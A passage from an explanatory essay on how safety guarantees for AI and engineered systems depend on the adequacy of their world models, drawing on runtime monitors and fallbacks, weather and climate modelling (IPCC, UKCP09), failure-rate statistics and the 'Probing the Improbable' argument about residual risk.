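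UNISafe, a filter from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), tries to act before any misfit appears. It makes several predictions of what will happen next and treats strong disagreement among them as a danger, for example when a robot playing Jenga is about to do something unlike its training data. But predictors trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction without disagreeing. Check-VLA, one of the systems reviewed in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), instead checks a robot's planned actions against a separately trained model that stays fixed.

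Several of these monitors set their alarm threshold from past examples. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot handling a bottle switches to a fallback when the predicted chance of a spill exceeds a threshold set from past spills. This limits the share of future spills the monitor will miss, but only if new situations resemble the old ones, so the limit is least dependable when the world has changed. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) adds that calibrating a model's probabilities can't make up for a missing variable.

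### How weather forecasters use the misfit

Comparing forecasts with later weather showed where AI models underestimate extremes. Forecasters also make such comparisons every few hours, subtracting a short-range forecast from each new observation as a routine part of producing the next forecast. A single difference is weak evidence of a problem, since both the forecast and the instrument have random errors. But if those errors typically add up to 1°C, the average of 400 independent differences should be within about 0.1°C of zero, so a persistent average of 0.3°C means something is wrong.

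When a forecast disagrees with a satellite reading, the error may be in the satellite's sensor rather than the model. Forecasters estimate and remove sensor biases, but if they mistake a model error for a sensor bias, they will alter good readings to match a bad forecast. To guard against this, they use instruments with small biases, such as weather balloons, as a reference.

*4D-Var*, short for four-dimensional variational assimilation, is a common way to combine forecasts and observations. It searches for the starting state whose forecast best fits all the observations over several hours, without straying too far from the previous forecast. The ordinary version assumes that the model is perfect over those hours, so it can reduce the misfit only by changing the starting state. *Weak-constraint 4D-Var* also estimates a correction to the model's equations. It minimizes the sum of three squared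 quantities, each divided by its expected variance: the change to the starting state, the remaining misfit and the correction.

The tank with the gutter shows the difference. The level starts at 1 and really rises by 2 per time unit, but the model says 1. Readings at times 1 to 4 give 3, 5, 7 and 9. If every expected variance is 1, the two methods give these results:

| | Starting level | Extra inflow | Level at time 5 |
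|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Ordinary 4D-Var | 3 | 0 (assumed) | 8 |
| Weak-constraint 4D-Var | 1.18 | 0.91 | 10.7 |

The ordinary method overestimates how full the tank was at the start. The weak-constraint method finds most of the missing inflow, but it can't identify a gutter as the source or predict that the inflow will stop when the rain does.

Since 2020, ECMWF has used an improved version of weak-constraint 4D-Var in the stratosphere, where it reduced temperature biases by up to half. The method is harder to use lower in the atmosphere, where errors in the model look much like errors in the starting state.

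A verifier could use such a correction too, but it would have to repeat the safety proof with the corrected model. Delgrange proposes doing this continuously. When the safety margin shrinks, the system would collect more data or refine its model, and the verifier could reject risky changes to the controller.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a system has run for *t* hours without an alarm or an accident. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of this is e^(−*λt*), the standard reliability formula in the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. This chance is 5% when *λt* is about 3, so an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*t*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it also applies to error-free checks of a model.

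To support a failure rate below one per million hours, the engineer needs about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take one machine 342 years. A thousand machines running continuously would take 125 days. If one of them fails during that time, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million hours. These figures assume that conditions stay the same, so hours run in dry weather are not evidence of the failure rate in storms.

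A monitor can reduce the amount of testing. Suppose dangerous deviations from the model occur less than once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback mishandle fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Harm then occurs less than once in a million hours. By the rule of three, establishing the first claim with 95% confidence takes 3,000 hours without a dangerous deviation, and establishing the second with the same confidence takes 3,000 deviations, all handled correctly. Engineers can create those deviations on purpose. They can then be at least 90% confident that both claims hold.

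But the deviations they create must resemble the real ones. An engineer who has never thought of the gutter will test the monitor on stuck valves and faulty gauges, but not on deviations caused by the gutter.

### Is there enough time?

A monitor prevents harm only if detecting the problem and carrying out the fallback together take less time than the harm does. Return to the first tank, where the valve takes two time units to close and the rim is at 13. Suppose the monitor reads the gauge once per time unit, and rain from the gutter begins while the tank is filling:

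- If the rain begins at level 6, the level is at most 8 when the monitor notices. The valve closes while the water rises by 4 more, so the peak is at most 12. Without the monitor, the controller would have waited until 10 and the tank would have overflowed.
- If the rain begins at level 8, the level may be 10 before the monitor notices. Closing the valve then gives a peak of 14, so the monitor doesn't help.

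If the gauge is read ten times as often, the tank can be saved when its level is below 8.8 as the rain begins, up from 7. If the level is already above 9, even instant detection can't save the tank, because the valve closes too slowly. To cover those cases, the engineer has to close the valve earlier in dry weather too. How much earlier depends on how fast the unknown inflow could be, so the engineer still needs a limit on the model's error, even with the monitor.

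*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that had to warn 0.25 seconds before failure. In simulated flights, it missed no more failures than its statistical limit allowed. A quarter of a second is hardly enough time for a pilot to react, but it might be enough for an automatic fallback.

The usefulness of a late alarm also depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. A monitor can discard a bad command before it reaches the valve. Once a physical effect has occurred, as Mitsch and Platzer write, "there is no way of reverting time and trying something else". If harm builds up gradually, as when a tank is filling, the fallback can still prevent most of it. If a single action is enough to cause the harm, an alarm afterwards comes too late. For example, once a company has shipped a dangerous DNA sequence, switching off the machine that made it won't bring it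 back.

For such actions, the check has to happen before the action, when the only evidence is the model's prediction, so the guarantee again holds only relative to the model. Developers can sometimes keep an action reversible for a while, for example by holding the DNA for a week before shipping it, but this helps only if new evidence is likely to arrive during that week.

### Why a fallback needs its own model

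The fallback can't always be to stop. A car that brakes on ice may slide into the next lane, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. Someone has to show that the fallback leads to safety, and this requires a model of what the fallback does.

A fallback can't safely rely on the model that has just failed. In the tank's original model, closing the valve always works, but it won't work if the alarm went off because a burst pipe is adding 3, which is more than the tank can drain. UNISafe's fallback has a similar weakness, because it was trained in the same learned model whose errors the monitor is meant to catch.

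The fallback's model should therefore assume less than the main model does. For the tank, it might assume only that the extra inflow stays below 2. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with a backup system of this kind.

The fallback also has to be available when the monitor raises an alarm. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a method in which a robot keeps an escape plan ready at every step. The plan must bring the robot to a safe region within a fixed number of steps, as long as disturbances stay within a set limit. The proof assumes that the monitor doesn't miss a fault in the robot's perception before it triggers the escape.

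### When the misfit comes after the decision

In a climate-like task, it may take years to notice that the model is wrong. Suppose a model predicts warming of 0.3°C per decade, the real rate is 0.2°C, and natural variation typically moves each year's temperature by 0.1°C. Even if the variation is independent from year to year, it takes about 17 years for the difference between the two trends to reach twice its standard error. By then a government may have built its sea walls to the wrong height, and it has no simpler climate to switch to.

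Sometimes a wrong model fits all the data that a monitor checks. A monitor that checked only the temperature would have passed both of the climate models with cancelling errors until the air became cleaner. Monitoring more quantities, such as the Earth's energy balance, can reveal errors that don't show up in the temperature.

Errors in fast processes can show up early even when their consequences are slow. In 2007 Mark Rodwell and Tim Palmer started versions of a climate model from real weather and examined the models' errors in the first few time steps. These errors gave them reason to reject or give less weight to some versions, including ones that implied extreme warming. But a few hours of weather can't test a process that takes decades, such as the melting of an ice sheet.

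AI developers can gain some time by releasing a system to a small group first, so that any mismatch between the world model and reality appears while the harm is still limited. But a small trial won't reveal slow reactions, such as cities redesigning their crossings around self-driving cars.

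## What is a stated failure probability worth if the model may be wrong?

When evidence that a model is wrong would arrive too late, people have to act on the failure probability they were given beforehand. Suppose a verifier has certified that a system has at most a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster each year. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is only the probability of disaster assuming the argument behind it is sound. The chance that the argument is flawed is usually far greater than one in a billion.

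### Two sources of risk

The total risk has two parts:

risk = (risk if the model is right × chance that it is right) + (risk if the model is wrong × chance that it is wrong).

Every model is wrong somewhere, so we need a weaker standard than correctness. Ord and colleagues call a model *adequate* if it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the task requires. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many tasks, but not for calculating how electrons move in an atom.

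| Certified risk per year | Chance the model is wrong | Risk per year if it is wrong | Total risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1.09 in 1,000 |

In the first row, the total is 10,000 times the certified risk, and 99.99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Making the certified risk a thousand times smaller, as in the second row, barely changes the total, but making the model ten times less likely to be wrong cuts it by a factor of ten. The third row is the example Ord and colleagues use. In the last row, the guarantee is much weaker, and the certified risk is off by only 9%.

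If the argument for a certified risk of one in a billion is flawed, the real risk is likely to be higher, because almost any other value would be higher. With a certified risk of 30%, a flaw could just as well mean that the real risk is lower.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a far smaller number, putting the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could be that sure that the reasoning behind the number contains no mistake.

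### How often are such arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds: the background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may be inadequate, or someone may have miscalculated. They suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations as a reasonable guess, since hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them. A safety analysis for an earlier American collider, RHIC, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%.

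Formal verification makes a miscalculation very unlikely, but it doesn't make the theory or the model any more likely to be adequate. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied much of the energy. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His error was in the theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth.

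To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues use a study of retracted biomedical papers. According to the study, journals would retract an estimated 0.1% to 1% of papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. This rate is a weak guide to how often world models are wrong, because many flawed papers are never retracted and a medical paper has little in common with a model of a power grid. The track record of similar models would be a better guide, but none exists yet for new kinds of AI system.

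The risk *if the model is wrong* is even harder to estimate. Part of the safety argument for RHIC was that the Earth and Moon had survived similar collisions caused by cosmic rays. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning. If such collisions did destroy planets, only people on planets that had survived by luck would be left to consider the question. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw in the original argument didn't mean that the collider was dangerous.

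Developers can reduce both numbers. A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Mangano and Steven Giddings built their analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider this way. They argued that any black holes would evaporate at once. Black holes that didn't evaporate would be unable to lose their electric charge, so similar ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without destroying it. If that was wrong too, the black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Two world models based on the same textbooks would be much less independent.

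To reduce the risk if the model is wrong, developers need protection that doesn't rely on the model, such as a lid on the water tank.

No argument for the safety of anything is certain, so this reasoning, taken too far, might seem to forbid everything. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers a similar objection, known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous harm. It replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It accepts that these probabilities are imprecise and contested, but argues that people have to work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

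### How the IPCC allowed for wrong models

Climate scientists have had to put the second kind of risk into words. In the IPCC's fifth assessment (2013), the middle 90% of the models' results for the highest path of greenhouse gas concentrations ran from 2.6 to 4.8°C of warming by the end of the century. The panel called this range "likely", which on its scale means a probability between 66% and 100%. Thompson and Smith's two-thirds chance comes from this scale. The philosopher Wendy Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* (2014), takes such statements more loosely to mean that current knowledge gives no reason to favour any value between 66% and 100% over another. On either reading, the chance of an outcome outside the range could be as high as a third, even though only 10% of the models' results fell outside it.

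According to Thompson and Smith, the lead authors of the chapter made this judgement. The chapter, the IPCC's *Long-term Climate Change*, gives several grounds for it:

- The modelling centres had not designed their set of models to cover the full range of uncertainty. As the IPCC explains in the same chapter, there were few models, centres contributed them voluntarily, and some faults were common to all of them.
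- Other evidence, including observations, gave a similar range for how much the Earth warms while carbon dioxide is rising. This was a reason to keep the models' range.
- The heating effect of gases and particles was also uncertain. The lead authors allowed for this by calling the range "likely" instead of "very likely", which would have meant at least 90%.

The chapter calls the result an expert assessment that is "not probabilistic". No formula derives the 66% figure from these grounds. The judgement covers only the global average temperature. The chapter assigns it high confidence for the end of the century but only medium confidence for the middle, because carbon dioxide will dominate the other influences on temperature by 2100.

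The fifth assessment had kept the models' range and lowered the probability attached to it. The sixth, in 2021, changed the range itself, using observed warming and other evidence on climate sensitivity to correct for the models that projected too much warming. It could then call the new range "very likely". For its highest emissions path, that range was 3.3 to 5.7°C above the temperature of the late nineteenth century. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) adds that scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

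Parker thinks that broad categories like these suit climate science better than exact probabilities. Nobody knows the climate well enough to say that a probability is 0.38 and not 0.37 or 0.39. Broad categories are also less sensitive to arbitrary choices that modellers made years earlier. But the lowest category on the fifth assessment's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so experts who use that scale cannot express a probability of one in a billion.

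### Adding the error to the model

Statisticians have a more formal method, which Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan set out in 2001. They treat an observation as the sum of three things:

observation = model's output with the best parameter values + *discrepancy* + measurement error.

The discrepancy is the structural error that remains when the model's parameters are as good as they can be. It is unknown, so the statistician gives it a probability distribution and updates this as data arrive. Without this term, the fitting procedure treats every error as an error in the parameters. More data then make the parameter estimates more precise but leave them wrong, as happened to the engineer who pooled the tank's dry and rainy days.

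The method works best within the range of the data. Suppose the tank's controller now sends the "close" signal at 8. The model puts the peak at 8 + 2*r*, where *r* is the rate at which the water rises, but the real peaks are slightly higher. The excess is 0.2 when *r* is 1 and about 0.08 when *r* is 0.5, and each measurement could be off by 0.05. The excess might be proportional to *r*, or to its square:

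| | Excess at *r* = 0.5 | Excess at *r* = 1 | Peak at *r* = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to *r* | 0.10 | 0.2 | 12.84 |
| Proportional to *r*² | 0.05 | 0.2 | 13.37 |

Both fit the measurements, and for any rate between 0.5 and 1 it hardly matters which is right. But in a storm that raises the water at 2.2, the tank stays below its rim at 13 in the first case and overflows in the second. To choose between them, the engineer has to know something about what causes the excess.

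Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan reached the same conclusion for the general case in 2014. A discrepancy term helps with predictions inside the range of the data even if the statistician knows little about the discrepancy, but predictions outside that range depend on realistic prior knowledge of how it behaves. A verifier who adds such a term for untested conditions therefore needs a reason, from physics or elsewhere, for its form.

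### The UK's 2009 climate projections

The British government tried this method on a large scale in UKCP09, a set of projections meant to help planners decide on things like flood defences and water supplies. It gave probabilities for the local climate up to 2100 in squares 25 km wide, small enough for London and Oxford to have separate projections. Under medium emissions, for example, the central estimate was a 20 to 30% fall in summer rainfall in central London.

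The scientists started from a Met Office climate model with cells about 300 km wide. To save computing time, they mostly used a version that treated the ocean as a layer of water 50 metres deep with no currents. Experts picked 31 important parameters and gave a plausible range for each. The scientists made 280 runs with different parameter values, later added 17 runs of the full model, and used a statistical formula to estimate the results for all the other combinations. They gave more weight to values that reproduced the past climate well. A regional model then supplied the local detail.

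Nobody can measure how far their model is from the real future climate, so they estimated this discrepancy by using 12 other climate models as stand-ins for the real climate. For each one, they found the parameter values that made their own model match it best and recorded the remaining difference. They used the average and spread of these 12 differences as the discrepancy term.

The philosopher Roman Frigg and two colleagues criticized this step in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models* (2013) and more fully in *An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (2015). The 12 models share faults with the model they were used to test. For example, they all make mountain ranges such as the Andes too low and too smooth. The critics compared the method to predicting Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory, which gets the orbit slightly wrong. Comparing one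 Newtonian model with 12 others wouldn't show the error. They worried more that the range of projections was in the wrong place than that it was too narrow.

The UKCP09 scientists had likewise described their discrepancy term as a likely lower bound on the uncertainty from structural error. But to guarantee safety, a verifier needs an upper bound on how far the model can be from reality.

Frigg and colleagues also objected to how the project chose its starting probabilities. The project treated all values in the middle three-quarters of each expert's range as equally likely. One parameter was the speed at which ice falls out of clouds, but a modeller could instead use the time the ice stays in them, which is inversely proportional to the speed. Suppose both run from 0.5 to 2 in suitable units. The chance of a speed below 1 is one in three if all speeds are equally likely, but two in three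 if all times are. The project had tested other starting probabilities and found modest effects, but the critics replied that these were too similar to the original ones to settle the matter.

Another of their arguments is that 53 versions of the model missed the observed values of 32 climate variables by 5 to 8 standard deviations on average. These errors may be less serious than they sound, because the standard deviation here measures how much the observations vary, so even a small error in a very steady quantity counts as many standard deviations.

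An anonymous referee of the 2015 paper defended the project, saying that the scientists knew these limits and had not meant people to base decisions directly on the numbers. The project's briefing report calls the probabilities themselves uncertain, but it also calls them appropriate for informing decisions on adaptation, and the project published worked examples on overheating buildings and flood policy. Parker also found the advice confusing, because the project told users they could generally rely on the distribution between the 10% and 90% levels but admitted elsewhere that it had left out some significant sources of uncertainty.

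In *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) call most of the claims by Frigg's group overstated. They mainly dispute the general argument against nonlinear models, which includes the hawkmoth effect. The criticism of UKCP09 doesn't depend on that argument, only on the fact that climate models share errors, which the project's own scientists accepted. These shared errors show that the local probabilities were less certain than they looked, but not that they were wrong.

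Cutting off the distribution at 10% and 90% would make it useless for certifying safety against rare disasters, which lie in the tails that users were told to ignore.

### Adequate for what?

Thompson and Smith warn against using a model for a decision merely because it is the best available. It may still be too poor for the decision, and people would then do better to rely on something else. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which differs from how accurately it represents its subject. For example, a climate model may be adequate for projecting global warming but not for projecting London's rainfall.

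Applied to a certified AI system, this replaces the unanswerable question of whether the world model is true with three that people can investigate. They need to know which quantity the model has to get right, under which conditions, and with what margin for error. Take the warehouse robot that moves at 1 metre per second, needs half a second to stop, and brakes when anyone comes within 1.5 metres:

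| Question | Answer for the robot | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Which quantity? | The distance between a moving robot and the nearest person | Braking tests and measurements of how fast people move |
| Which conditions? | People move at up to 2 metres per second, the robot can see them 1.5 metres away, and the floor is dry | Records from this warehouse and a check for blind corners |
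| What margin? | None: a person at full speed arrives just as the robot stops | The same measurements, including their errors |

The last row shows a weakness that doesn't appear in the proof. If the robot brakes at 2 metres instead, it will stop in time even for people moving at 3 metres per second, so the model can be wrong about people's speed by half and still be adequate. It may also be quite wrong about how boxes fall off shelves without affecting this guarantee.

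Frigg and colleagues would add a time limit. They want projections to come with evidence of how far ahead people can trust them and when to expect them to fail. For the robot, this might mean the certificate expires when the warehouse layout changes.

The judgement is still hard to make. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2024) lists obstacles that include scarce observations, models too opaque to inspect, and uncertainty about how to measure a model's quality. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) adds another, using an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. Something similar could happen if a developer certified a robot for one warehouse and a customer used it in another, because the developer wouldn't know the new purpose and the customer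 might not know the original conditions.

How much evidence to demand also depends on the stakes. Parker describes a classic argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner that scientists who accept a hypothesis also judge how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly ask for stronger evidence that a medical procedure is safe for children than that a batch of shampoo bottles meets its specification. Whoever declares a world model adequate makes this kind of judgement for everyone the system could harm, which is a good reason not to leave it to the developer alone.

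### Keeping the proof and the judgement apart

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways set out their reasons for thinking a system safe in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given place. A safety case for a certified AI system could report three things separately:

1. **What the verifier proved.** In the stated world model, the risk of disaster is at most one in a billion per year. Anyone can rerun the check.
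2. **How likely the model is to be inadequate.** Named experts put this between 0.1% and 5%, and give their grounds and the conditions they considered.
3. **The risk if it is inadequate.** The experts put this between one in 10,000 and one in 100 per year, depending on how well the fallback works without the model.

Multiplying the last two gives a total between one in 10 million and one in 2,000 per year. If the safety specification allows one in a million, nobody can say whether the system meets it. A regulator can still see from this result that a better proof wouldn't help, but a better fallback or more evidence about the model might.

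A developer could instead report a single figure from this range, such as the one in 100,000 in the first row of the earlier table. That figure may be a sensible average, and a regulator who has to say yes or no will need something like it. But it no longer shows how much rests on proof and how much on opinion, and it hides two other things.

The same failure probability can describe very different patterns of accidents. Suppose a thousand machines each have a risk of one in 100,000 per year. If their accidents are independent, there will be about one accident per century. If all the machines rely on the same world model, there could instead be a 99% chance of almost no accidents and a 1% chance of about one every year. The average is the same, but an insurer or a government would prepare for the two cases very differently.

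The single figure also makes it harder to learn from experience. Suppose the machines together complete 3,000 years of operation without an accident. If the risk really were a constant one in 100,000 per year, people would learn almost nothing from this record. They can learn much more by separating the chance that the model is wrong from the risk if it is wrong. If the model were wrong and the risk were one in 1,000 per year, this record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is wrong therefore falls from 1% to about 0.05%, and the total risk falls to about one in 2 million per year. This holds only if a wrong model would have caused accidents in the conditions the machines have operated in so far.

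Ord and colleagues suggest having one team of experts assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with the teams taking turns criticizing each other. They also suggest checking whether the argument correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents. For the warehouse robot, these might be near misses. If the model predicts ten a month and the warehouse has forty, the experts have reason to doubt the model before anyone gets hurt.
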